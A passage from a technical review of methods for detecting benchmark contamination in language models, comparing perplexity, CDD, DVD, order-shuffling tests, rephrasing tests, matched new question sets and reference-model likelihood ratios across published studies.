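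| | DetCon | Pythia experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | about 7 billion parameters | 70 to 410 million |
| Text used for perplexity | the official answer, given the prompt | the prompt |
| Leaked text | original and rephrased items | original items |
| Source of clean results | the base model before fine-tuning | held-back items in the same fine-tuned model |
| Thresholds | fixed in advance | fitted to the test items |
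| AUC of CDD | 0.761 and 0.846 | 0.50 to 0.96 |
| AUC of perplexity | 0.491 and 0.699 | 0.58 to 1.00 |

(The AUCs for the Pythia experiments are for ten copies.)

Thresholds cannot fully explain the reversed order, because it also appears in AUC. Rephrased leaks probably can't either. They put perplexity at a disadvantage, since a model that has learned a different solution won't necessarily assign a high probability to the official one. But Dong and colleagues report that CDD also did best on verbatim leaks that the model had seen only a few times, whereas in Sela's experiments CDD failed when contamination was light.

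Sela attributes this to the number of trainable parameters. Rank-8 LoRA trains about 4 million parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model but only 98,000 in the smallest Pythia model. CDD began to work at rank 256, which trains between 3 and 25 million parameters.

Sela's results do not fit this explanation well. Full fine-tuning of the 160-million-parameter model adjusted 162 million parameters, yet CDD's AUC was 0.50 after three epochs with ten copies of GSM8K. The 410-million-parameter model with rank-8 LoRA had only 786,000 trainable parameters, but CDD's accuracy was 0.92 after 20 epochs. The size of the underlying model and the length of training must also matter. An effect of model size would fit the DetCon results, where a single exposure greatly increased exact repeats in CodeLlama, but Sela warns against extrapolating from small models to larger ones.

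The choice of text used to compute perplexity may also matter a great deal. In one fine-tuning dataset that Fu and colleagues tested, perplexity had an AUC of 0.625 over the first 50 tokens and 0.994 over the first 200. They link this difference to fine-tuning, in which the opening tokens often serve as a prompt that the model reads but isn't trained to predict. Perplexity on the prompt worked well for Sela, but it might fail on a model trained only to predict the answers.

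DetCon's design may also have hurt perplexity's performance, because each benchmark's results came from two different base models. If one model assigns all the answers lower probability than the other does, a leaked item in that model can have a higher perplexity than a clean item in the other. This would affect CDD less if both base models rarely repeated their answers.

CDD can miss heavy contamination that token probabilities reveal, but it can outperform perplexity on larger models. The explanations for this reversal are conjecture, because neither study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed. Running Sela's controls on a 7-billion-parameter model, with perplexity measured on both prompt and answer, would resolve much of the uncertainty.

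### Leaks from pretraining

Both studies simulated leaks by fine-tuning, which gives a model concentrated exposure to the test items. In pretraining, the first and largest round of training, a benchmark item may appear once or twice among trillions of tokens.

Fu and colleagues tested three kinds of signal on data from both stages: perplexity; token memorisation, which is the share of a text's tokens that were among the model's top few predictions; and the average entropy of the model's next-token predictions along the text. They sampled up to 1,000 texts from each dataset's training split and up to 1,000 from its test or validation split. Both groups came from the same domain, because a difference in subject can easily be mistaken for a difference in membership.

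The table gives AUCs for the five datasets on which detection worked best on average for Pythia and OLMo 2.

| Model and data | Stage | Perplexity, first 200 tokens | Token memorisation, top 25 | Entropy, top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B, arXiv papers | pretraining | 0.509 | 0.516 | 0.519 |
| OLMo 2 7B, Isabelle code | pretraining | 0.516 | 0.592 | 0.525 |
| Zephyr-7B, UltraChat | fine-tuning | 0.601 | 0.531 | 0.540 |
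| BioMistral-NLU-7B, DC-MTSample | fine-tuning | 0.589 | 0.503 | 0.541 |
| BioMistral-NLU-7B, RE-2012temp | fine-tuning | 0.994 | 0.489 | 0.931 |

On pretraining data, almost all results were close to chance, and this held for Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues suspect that models learn the general patterns of pretraining text rather than individual passages. The last two rows come from the same model and the same fine-tuning run, so the training procedure alone cannot explain why detection was nearly perfect on one dataset and poor on the other.

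The entropy test is related to CDD, but it measures how certain the model is about each next token of a given text, while CDD measures how much the model's own complete answers vary. A model could be uncertain about the tokens of the official solution and still repeatedly write a different solution of its own.

In *Identifying Data Contamination in LLMs for Mathematical Benchmarks*, Mathis (2025) tested CDD on pretraining leaks as well. The test used MathCONTA, a dataset Mathis built from 100 mathematics problems with worked solutions. Half appear word for word in OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages. The other half came from German textbooks available only offline, posts published after the start of 2024, or Mathis's own writing. Both halves have the same mix of word problems, contest problems and forum questions. All four models tested, with 7 to 13 billion parameters,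 had trained on OpenWebMath at least once.

Mathis tuned six types of detector on 70 of the problems and tested them on the other 30. With results pooled over the four models, Min-k% Prob had the highest accuracy, 0.56. CDD had 0.48, as did a version of it that compared short continuations from three points in each text. No method was significantly better than guessing, and a majority vote among the detectors did no better on individual models.

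The pooled results cover 120 predictions about only 30 different problems, so this small test is evidence against a strong detector but could easily have missed a weak one. The models may also have hardly remembered the leaked solutions, in which case no method that relies on memorised answers could have detected the leaks. The models solved 28% of the leaked problems and 20% of the new ones, a gap that was not statistically significant.

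### Repetition without a leak

CDD can easily raise a false alarm on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has four options and the prompt asks for the letter alone. The greedy answer is then one token long, so the limit of 5% of the answer's length permits no edits, and peakedness is the share of samples that match the greedy answer.

The next table shows this for a model that has never seen the question. The model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other three letters. The last two columns give the chance that CDD flags the question when it uses 50 samples.

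| State of the model | Favourite letter at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.8 | Flagged at the usual threshold, 0.01 | Flagged at the ChatGPT threshold, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25 | over 99.9% | 74% |
| Leaning towards one option | 0.50 | 0.57 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.95 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Even a model that only guesses would trigger the usual threshold almost every time. A higher threshold would exclude the guesses, but it would not distinguish a memorised answer from one the model knows or from a confident mistake. Fu and colleagues, who raised this objection, did not measure how often such false alarms occur.

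Asking the model to explain its choice would make the answers longer and more varied. But CDD compares only the first 100 tokens, so it might miss the answer letter if the explanation is long. The score would then reflect how the model tends to begin an explanation.

Training can also make answers less varied without any leak. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, can cause output collapse. Instruction tuning may also reduce variety, although Dong and colleagues' HumanEval measurements could not separate its effect from that of leakage.

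Two results suggest that the effect is far from universal. In Sela's fully fine-tuned model, peakedness on held-back GSM8K problems stayed at zero after ten copies of the leaked problems, although the model had just trained on hundreds of solutions in the same format. Mathis found that the instruction-tuned model OLMo-7B-Instruct had a peakedness of zero on both leaked and new problems, even when the edit limit was 30% of the answer's length, or up to 60 edits in a 200-token answer. Both results concern mathematics, where solutions are fairly long, so they offer little reassurance about short answers or tasks with one standard way of answering.

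### High variance as a sign of leaked variants

A newer method, DVD (Detection via Variance of generation Distribution), looks for almost the opposite pattern. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose that a model trained on variants of a test item will answer it inconsistently. Some of its answers follow a remembered solution, and others drift into improvised reasoning.

The tester samples 50 answers and finds the 20 least likely tokens in each. The "synthetic difficulty" of an answer is

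D = (1/L) Σ ln pⱼ,

where the sum runs over those 20 tokens, pⱼ is the probability of each, and L is the length of the answer in tokens. The DVD score is the variance of D across the 50 answers, and a high score counts as evidence of leakage. Unlike CDD, the method needs token probabilities.

Suppose the model answers from memory with probability π and improvises otherwise. If D has mean μ_M and variance σ_M² for remembered answers, and μ_U and σ_U² for improvised ones, the total variance is

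πσ_M² + (1 − π)σ_U² + π(1 − π)(μ_M − μ_U)².

The last term comes from the model switching between the two kinds of answer. It is largest when the model gives each kind half the time and zero when it always gives the same kind.

This formula shows how DVD relates to CDD. In an invented example, the two means are −0.2 and −1.0, and the two variances are 0.0025 and 0.04. Remembered answers in this example are near-copies of the greedy answer, and improvised ones never are.

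| Share of answers from memory | CDD's peakedness | DVD's variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.181 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.064 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.003 |

Both scores rise at first, so the two methods agree on a partly memorised item. As memorisation becomes complete, peakedness keeps rising but the variance falls. With these numbers, an item that the model answers from memory more than about 94% of the time has a lower variance than a clean item, so DVD would rank it as less suspicious. Leakage can therefore raise or lower the variance, depending on how thoroughly the model has memorised the item, which the tester does not know.

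Liang and colleagues tested DVD on Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics problems) and SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from many disciplines). They had GPT-4o rewrite the items by changing names, settings, numbers and the order of the text. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on the rewritten items, using either one epoch of full fine-tuning or ten epochs of LoRA. DVD's AUC was between 0.667 and 0.771 in all 16 combinations. CDD's AUC was between 0.494 and 0.600, much lower than in DetCon, where CDD had detected rephrased leaks well.

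The kind of variant may explain this difference. DetCon's variants mostly gave another correct solution to the same problem, which a model could memorise and repeat. Many of Liang and colleagues' variants have different answers from the original problems. One original problem asks for the largest possible value of one of five real numbers that sum to 8 and whose squares sum to 16. The answer is 3.2. In the variant the sums are 10 and 20, so all five numbers must equal 2. A model that had memorised the variant's solution would have learned a useful method but the wrong answer. Its answers to the original could then vary a good deal in wording, and CDD would find few near-copies. Training on such variants is close to practising similar exercises, so it is debatable whether DVD detects leaked test items or familiarity with a type of problem.

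The evidence that models switch between two states can also be read in other ways. Liang and colleagues plotted the summed log-probabilities of the least likely tokens for a sample of 100 items, and found two peaks for leaked items and one for clean items. If each plot combines answers to many items, the two peaks could come from two groups of items, without the model switching states on any single item. In a case study, they also describe the difficulty of answers to leaked items as "low and stable", which would mean a low variance rather than a high one.

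The leaked and clean items may have differed before training. On SuperGPQA, the AUC of ordinary loss was between 0.33 and 0.41 for every Qwen model and both types of fine-tuning. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the models usually gave lower probability to the official answers for leaked items than to those for clean items, the opposite of what training should do. A difference in difficulty or answer length between the two groups could produce this pattern and could also explain part of DVD's success. Scoring the same items on the models before fine-tuning would show how much of that success it explains.

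Length could also affect DVD directly. If the log-probabilities of the 20 least likely tokens sum to −30, then D is −0.30 for a 100-token answer and −0.10 for a 300-token answer. A model whose answers vary widely in length will have a high variance in D even if this sum is the same for every answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the score is sensitive to length and that open-ended tasks and tasks with several valid solutions have a higher baseline variance. They recommend calibrating the score separately for each type of task. Without this calibration, a clean problem with both a short textbook solution and a long improvised one could look like a leaked variant.

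## Altered and newly written questions as the reference

A tester can keep the model fixed and change the questions instead of sampling one question many times. The model answers each benchmark item and a counterpart, such as a rephrased version or a new problem of the same kind, and its behaviour on the counterpart is the reference. This removes some of CDD's false alarms, since a model that is confident about everything will be confident about both questions.

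The comparison requires counterparts that the model has not seen and that match the originals in every other respect. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, makes the second requirement testable by requiring that someone who sees only an item's text do no better than chance at guessing which set it came from. A developer can meet this requirement exactly by splitting a pool of items at random and training on one half. Outsiders can only approximate it, by commissioning a matched set of new items or using a held-out part of the same dataset. Items published after the model's training cutoff do not qualify, because topics and vocabulary change over time. On several datasets divided by date, a classifier that never queried the model could tell the two groups apart. Comparisons of agents on tasks from before and after a cutoff have the same weakness.

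The two requirements also conflict. A close paraphrase matches the original well, but a model that trained on the original has in effect seen much of the paraphrase too. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of a leak carries over to altered questions. Each of its 2,048 new programming tasks offered four values, and the right choice depended on a fact that a model could learn only in training. Singh fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the rest, so that every task had a score with and without exposure. Exposure raised accuracy by an average of 6.33 percentage points on the original tasks, 6.28 on paraphrases and 4.05 on versions with a different database layout or programming interface. A tester comparing scores on the originals and the paraphrases would therefore have found almost no gap.

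In Singh's design, the same fact decides the answer in every version of a question, which makes it easier for a model to apply what it learned from one version to the others. Schaeffer's small models had learned little beyond the exact text, and they lost their advantage when the wording changed. How well an altered question exposes a leak therefore depends on what the model learned from the leaked version, which the tester doesn't know.

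### Shuffling the order of the questions

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need to write counterparts by shuffling the order of the questions and leaving each one unchanged. Benchmarks usually circulate as files with the items in a fixed order. If every order was equally likely when the creators made the file, the items are exchangeable, and a model that has not trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than shuffled ones. A model that trained on the file may have learned which question follows which.

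The tester joins all the items into one long text, computes its log-probability, and repeats this for m random orders. If k of the shuffled versions have a higher log-probability than the published one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

Suppose the published order ranks above all 99 shuffles. Then k is 0 and the p-value is 1/100, or 0.01, because each of the 100 orders has the same chance of ranking first if the model is clean. If four shuffles ranked above the published order, the p-value would be 5/100.

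With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 0.01, and each shuffle requires another pass through the whole benchmark. Oren and colleagues therefore developed a second version of the test. It divides the benchmark into blocks of consecutive items, shuffles the items within each block several times, and subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the original order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

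To see how many copies the test needs, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of text that included ten test sets. Three appeared once, and the second version of the test failed to detect any of them, with p-values between 0.16 and 0.48. The other seven appeared between 10 and 100 times, and all had p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In a further experiment with one to seven copies, the threshold for reliable detection was around four.

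If the benchmark is exchangeable and the model has not learned from it, this test guarantees that a threshold of 0.05 produces a false alarm at most 5% of the time, whatever the model's size or tendencies. (The block version achieves this rate only approximately.) Few other methods satisfy the calibration premise so well. The test does not guarantee a limit on missed leaks, and Braun notes that it cannot detect paraphrases or items that leaked one at a time.

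The order test can miss most contaminated models. In *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers*, Yao, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) made six contaminated models by training Llama 3 8B and Qwen1.5 7B for 36 epochs on one of three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and MathQA (mathematics). Each model's score on its benchmark rose to between 92% and 98%, but the order test flagged only two models, both trained on MathQA. If the training presented items separately, the models may have had little chance to learn their order, though this would not explain the two detections. Yao and colleagues also trained 42 models on translations of the benchmarks into seven languages. The test flagged one of them, fewer than the two or so expected by chance.

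Exchangeability fails if the published order has a pattern that a clean model can use. In a history quiz sorted by date, for example, each question helps to predict the next, so even a clean model would assign a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one. Oren and colleagues also mention numbered items and duplicates as causes, and Fu and colleagues doubt that the assumption holds for coding and reasoning tasks. Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files were not exchangeable.

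To look for such patterns, they ran the test on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical literature, which should show no preference. This check can reveal a pattern but cannot rule one out, since a stronger model might detect one that BioMedLM misses. Benchmark creators can remove this doubt by shuffling the items before publishing them and saying so.

Oren and colleagues audited four general-purpose models on seven benchmarks other than MMLU, and only one of the 28 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.001 for Mistral 7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. About 3% of such audits would produce at least one value that low by chance, so this is at most a hint of leakage. For MMLU, they excluded the 14 suspect files and combined the remaining p-values, which gave 0.014 for Llama 2 7B and 0.011 for Mistral 7B. They regard these as heuristic evidence of mild contamination, because selecting files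 this way voids the test's statistical guarantee.

Researchers still use the test on models that reveal token probabilities. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) applied it to eight small models and the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, and found no significant results after correcting for the number of tests. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) used 10,000 shuffles, which lowers the smallest possible p-value to about 0.0001.

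### Substituting single words

The order test applies to whole datasets. For a single text, *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison* (2023) creates about 100 "neighbours" by replacing words with alternatives suggested by BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The tester subtracts the neighbours' average loss from the original's loss. A strongly negative result means that the model predicts the original much better than its near-copies, which is evidence that the text was in the training data. In the paper's tests, replacing one word worked better than replacing two or three, and using more neighbours generally improved the results.

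Fu and colleagues point out that the original may be more probable because the substitutes are rarer words. Suppose a clean model gives "car" a probability of 0.20 at some point in a question and "automobile" a probability of 0.01. The difference in log-probability is ln 20, or about 3.0, although the question hasn't leaked. A stricter threshold would not correct for this bias, because it varies from text to text. Some words have common synonyms and others have only rare ones, so the method partly measures how ordinary a text's wording is.

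Fu and colleagues cite later experiments on the Pile in which synonym substitution failed to detect training texts, as did random deletions and changes to spacing, characters or capital letters. Fine-tuning often makes leaks easier to detect, but not always. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, neighbour comparison had an average AUROC of about 0.51 across six benchmarks on a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on data that included them.

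### Comparing confidence on rephrased questions

Zhang, Lin and Wan (2024), in *PaCoST*, rephrase whole questions and compare the model's confidence in its answers. Their method, Paired Confidence Significance Testing, has three steps:

1. Another language model, Llama 2 Chat 7B, rephrases each question without changing its meaning or its numbers.
2. The suspect model answers both versions. For each version, the tester then shows it the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and records the probability of "Yes" as the confidence: c for the original and c′ for the rephrased question.
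3. A paired t-test checks whether the average difference d = c − c′ is above zero. The statistic is t = d̄ / (s/√n), where d̄ is the average difference, s is its standard deviation and n is the number of questions. A p-value below 0.05 counts as evidence of contamination.

Suppose the model is on average 0.02 more confident about the originals, with a standard deviation of 0.20. With 400 questions, t is 0.02/0.01 = 2 and the p-value is about 0.02, so PaCoST flags the benchmark. With 100 questions, t is 1 and the p-value is about 0.16, so PaCoST does not flag it. A very small difference in confidence is enough for PaCoST to flag a large benchmark.

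Zhang, Lin and Wan measure a model's confidence because accuracy can remain high on rephrased versions of leaked questions, much as Singh later found. They use the model's confidence in its own answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A simpler version that used confidence in the official answer failed to detect the leak in one of two contaminated models.

Their main validation used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security that is newer than the models they tested. They fine-tuned Llama 2 Chat 7B and Mistral 7B on the answers to 1,000 questions and kept 400 others as a clean comparison. These are the resulting p-values:

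| Model | 1,000 questions chosen for training | 400 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, after training on the 1,000 | 0.00000006 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, after training on the 1,000 | 0.0002 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2, before training | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Mistral, before training | 0.46 | 0.72 |

PaCoST was right in all eight cases. It also gave the right verdicts with samples as small as 100 questions, with five random seeds, and with Mistral as the rephrasing model.

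However, the clean results suggest that the two versions do not match perfectly. If rephrasing had no effect on a clean model, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the researchers ran the original Llama 2 on both groups of questions with five random seeds, all ten p-values were above 0.7, and seven were above 0.9. These tests overlap too much to count as ten separate pieces of evidence, but the model seems to have been more confident about the rephrased questions. This bias makes false alarms less likely on WMDP, but rephrasing could have the opposite effect on a benchmark where it makes questions less clear.

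Zhang, Lin and Wan then tested ten open models on six benchmarks, with 400 questions from each. Of the 60 p-values, 24 were below 0.05, compared with the three or so expected by chance. Seven would pass a strict (Bonferroni) correction for 60 tests. Every benchmark and nine of the ten models had at least one suspicious result. The researchers withheld the models' names.

Chance cannot explain so many low values, but poor rephrasing might explain some of them. Human annotators accepted about 90% of the rephrased versions of 200 WMDP questions, but the researchers report no such check for the six benchmarks. Two of these, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, are harder to rephrase than ordinary questions, because HellaSwag consists of unfinished passages and WinoGrande consists of sentences in which a small change of wording alters the answer. Running PaCoST on a model older than the benchmarks would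 show how much rephrasing alone lowers the model's confidence. Oren and colleagues used GPT-2 as such a model for MMLU.

### Replacing the wrong options

In the choice-confusion test, Yao and colleagues make multiple-choice questions easier by replacing each question's wrong options with correct answers to other questions and then shuffling the options. A question about the capital of France might now offer "Paris", "photosynthesis", "1789" and "a covalent bond". A model that understands the question should find this version easier, but one that has only memorised which answers are correct would recognise all four and might have to guess. The two versions need not be equally difficult, but the test requires a prediction of how much a clean model would improve.

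The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the original benchmark to the easier version.

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Trained on the English test set | Trained on one of seven translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MMLU | +26.3 | −17.0 | −42.7 to −9.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, ARC-Challenge | +12.7 | −59.9 | −53.5 to +13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, MathQA | +13.6 | +0.3 | +1.0 to +5.9 |
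| Qwen1.5 7B, MMLU | +17.5 | −17.3 | −7.5 to +4.4 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | +21.8 | −67.4 | −49.5 to −26.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B, MathQA | +5.7 | −0.2 | −0.9 to +4.6 |

The clean models always improved, and all but one of the contaminated models improved less or got worse. On the altered ARC-Challenge, many contaminated models scored 26% or 27%, about what they would get by guessing among four familiar answers. The exception was the Llama 3 model trained on the German translation of ARC-Challenge, which gained 13.8 points. That training had raised its score on the original benchmark by only 0.3 points, so whether this counts as a miss depends on whether contamination means that the training data contained translated test items or that those items inflated the score.

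These results are far better than those of the order test on the same models, but the contamination was extreme. As in DetCon, the clean models had no comparable training on other questions, so general damage from overtraining could explain part of the difference.

The test is also hard to interpret for strong models on easy benchmarks. A model that already answers 98% of the original questions correctly can gain at most two points, whether it memorised them or understands them. On MathQA, the Llama 3 model trained on the English test set went from 97.8% to 98.1%. A clean model of equal ability would show a similarly small gain.

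Low scores can be just as misleading. Among twelve publicly available models, Yao and colleagues single out Phi-2 as possibly contaminated on MMLU because it gained only 1.2 points. But it scored 23.8% on the original and 25.0% on the altered version, close to the 25% expected from guessing, so it may not have been able to handle the test format at all. They also suspect GLM-4 of contamination on ARC-Challenge, where it gained 5.5 points from 86.4%. Qwen2 7B gained 10.4 points from 84.8%, so a lack of room to improve doesn't fully explain GLM-4's smaller gain. Still, nobody knows how much clean models' gains vary at such high scores, so the error rate of inferring contamination from this difference is unknown.

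### Writing a matched set of new questions

A set of entirely new problems cannot contain traces of the leaked ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned such a set for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Human annotators wrote 2,108 problems without help from language models, using three GSM8K problems as examples each time and aiming for a given number of solution steps. Other annotators solved each problem independently, and the team discarded problems with conflicting answers. It then removed more problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K. The final set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

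The team checked in several ways how well GSM1k matches GSM8K. Annotators who saw four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, within sampling error of the 20% expected by chance. Braun proposes a similar test. Another group of annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, which were trained only on text from before GSM8K existed, each did about equally well on both sets, but they solve too few problems for this to be a sensitive check.

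Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k. Nearly all sizes and versions of the Phi and Mistral families did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little difference. For a model that solves about 70% of the problems, the difference between the two scores has a margin of error of about 3.6 points, so an 8-point gap is hard to attribute to chance. Gaps of two or three points are weak evidence about a single model, although a consistent pattern across a family is more informative.

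Researchers disagree about how much of the gap comes from leakage. Zhang, Da and colleagues take their results as substantial evidence that many models were trained on benchmark data. They found that models that assigned a higher probability to the GSM8K test set tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36, and they conclude that contamination is probably not the full explanation. Mixtral-8x22b assigned the test set the lowest probability of all the models and its instruction-tuned version assigned it the highest, yet their gaps were similar. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but gave the test set a fairly low probability. The team suggests that developers may have collected training problems similar to GSM8K or chosen the version of a model that scored best on it.

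*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes leakage from "benchmaxxing", in which developers optimise a model for a benchmark without training on the test items. It treats high scores that do not carry over to new or altered questions as a sign of benchmaxxing. To detect leakage, it looks for exact reproduction of test items that were absent from the prompt. On this view, the GSM1k gap measures how much of a score is specific to the benchmark but does not identify the cause. This interpretation fits the outliers better than the claim that the gap itself shows contamination.

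The absence of a gap doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated either. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Zhang, Da and colleagues think it unlikely that Mistral kept only its largest model free of leaked data. They think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model learns to solve such problems in general, even if it has also seen the test set.

New questions also stay unseen only for a limited time. The team kept GSM1k private at first but promised to publish it by June 2025, and testing commercial models meant sending the questions to their developers. Some newer benchmarks keep half of their questions permanently private. *GIM* (2026), a set of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, estimated the ability of 47 model configurations separately on its public and private questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of about 0.97, and no model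 stood out as better on the public questions. If few of the models had been able to train on the public questions by then, this result mainly shows that the two halves match, which would make a later gap easier to interpret.

### Generated counterparts and altered agent tasks

Commissioning more than a thousand problems is expensive, so researchers have tried to generate the matched set automatically. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) trains a text generator on part of the suspect dataset and has it write new endings for passages from the rest. Only the real endings could have been in the tested model's training data.

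Generated text differs from human text even when nothing has leaked, so the tester trains two classifiers to tell the real endings from the generated ones. The first uses only the text, while the second also uses a measure of how well the suspect model predicts it. If the second does significantly better, the model's behaviour contains information that the text alone does not, and the tester reports a leak. This method accepts that the counterparts fail Braun's requirement and tries to correct for the mismatch.

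This correction worked poorly on small datasets. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested the method on Pythia models of four sizes and four parts of the Pile, using 2,000 documents at a time to imitate the size of a benchmark. At a significance threshold of 0.1, the method detected none of the 16 cases in which the model had trained on the documents and gave false alarms in 4 of the 16 in which it had not. All four false alarms came from posts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Zarzecki and colleagues blame the poor results on the generator, which had too little text to learn to write convincing endings.

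A related method that uses real held-out documents detected 12 of the 16 leaks without a false alarm. But it gave false alarms when the held-out texts came from a different distribution, and the training and test portions of a benchmark may differ in this way. Across all the experiments, which covered 25 models and three methods, only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

MaxxBench evaluates coding agents, which work through a task in many steps, on altered versions of 89 tasks from the benchmark DeepSWE. It changes the tasks' requirements or starting code and updates the tests to match. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison between original and altered tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the originals and 62.5% of the altered ones. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any in the GSM1k study, but the altered tasks may be harder. Running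 a set of presumably clean models on both versions would show how much harder. ConStat, whose reference benchmarks include synthetic ones, uses other models for this purpose.

An altered task gives stronger evidence of contamination if memorising the original would lead a model to make one particular mistake. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit by Schaeffer and Räuker in which Kimi K3.1 was tested on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that existed only in the hidden tests as if they were part of the instructions. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. When the auditors edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi K3.1 kept following the old one. Extra difficulty could lower a model's score, but would not make it follow that specific rule. The evidence is weaker when the hidden rule follows common practice. For example,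 in a task to harmonise a melody in the style of a Bach chorale, Kimi-K3.1-Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but it could have learned similar ranges from any harmony textbook.

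## The probabilities of a second model as the reference

Instead of altering the questions, a tester can give the same questions to a second model, R, that has not trained on them. R's probabilities then stand in for the reference distribution. The usual statistic is the log-likelihood ratio,

Λ(x) = log P_M(x) − log P_R(x),

where M is the suspect model and x is the text of a benchmark item. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages this quantity over all the answers M might give, while here the tester computes it for one known text. Both models must reveal token probabilities. Because long texts have lower probabilities, testers usually divide each logarithm by the number of tokens.

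The ratio is useful because some texts are easy for every model. Let h_M(x) be the loss that M would have on the item without training on it, and let g_M(x) be the amount by which training on it lowers that loss. Then log P_M(x) = −h_M(x) + g_M(x). The same holds for R, so

Λ(x) = [h_R(x) − h_M(x)] + [g_M(x) − g_R(x)].

If the item would be equally hard for both models, the first bracket is zero. If R has not trained on the item, g_R is zero too, and only the effect of the leak remains.

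In this invented example, the figures are averages per token, in natural logarithms.

| | Easy item, not leaked | Hard item, leaked |
|---|---|---|
| log P_M | −0.80 | −2.10 |
| log P_R | −0.85 | −2.60 |
| Λ | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Perplexity under M | 2.2 | 8.2 |

A perplexity threshold would flag the easy item first, although only the hard one leaked. The ratio ranks them correctly.

### Finding a suitable second model

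Fu and colleagues state the basic requirement that R has not seen the item. For the formula to work, R must also predict unseen items about as well as M does. A stronger R might predict the hard item in the table at −2.00 without having seen it. The ratio would then be −0.10, and the tester would miss the leak. A weaker R produces positive ratios for clean items. A constant gap would only move the threshold, but a weak R may nearly match M on everyday prose and fall far behind on chemistry. Differences in training data have a similar effect. If M was trained on much more mathematics than R, every mathematics problem will look somewhat leaked.

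Averaging log-probabilities per token adds another error when the models use different tokenisers. Suppose both models assign a text a total log-probability of −240, but M's tokeniser divides it into 120 tokens and R's into 150. The averages are −2.0 and −1.6, so the log ratio is −0.4 although the models agree on the text's probability. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes instead avoids this.

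Public models rarely meet both requirements. Developers tend to collect whatever text they find on the web, so their training sets overlap, and a benchmark that leaked into one probably leaked into others. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried eight reference models on the Pythia family, which was trained on the Pile. In each domain, they compared 1,000 texts from the Pile's training set with 1,000 from its test set. The table gives AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia with five of the reference models.

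| Reference model | Wikipedia | Web pages | arXiv papers | Hacker News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (loss alone) | 0.516 | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.518 |
| GPT-2 | 0.514 | 0.548 | 0.546 | 0.534 |
| SILO | 0.529 | 0.541 | 0.540 | 0.453 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.546 | 0.545 | 0.538 | 0.545 |
| StableLM 3B | 0.579 | 0.582 | 0.555 | 0.565 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.517 | 0.555 | 0.581 | 0.561 |

Even the best choices were only slightly better than guessing. SILO's result on Hacker News is below chance, probably because its training data included Hacker News posts from the Pile. If R remembers a leaked text better than M does, the ratio for that text is negative. (DM Mathematics, another part of the Pile in SILO's training data, shows no such drop.)

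The smaller Pythia was also trained on the Pile, so comparing a model with it shows only which of the two memorized more. On arXiv papers, the comparison's AUC was 0.581 when the tested model had 12 billion parameters, but 0.472 when the tested model had 160 million and so had probably memorized less than the reference.

StableLM was the best reference overall, although its training data overlapped heavily with the Pile. Duan and colleagues suggest that its much larger training set let it predict unseen text about as well as the biggest Pythia models, without memorising individual Pile texts as strongly. But with OLMo 7B as the suspect, the same reference gave an AUC of only 0.488 on Wikipedia. Finding the best reference by trial requires known members and non-members, which someone auditing a closed model does not have.

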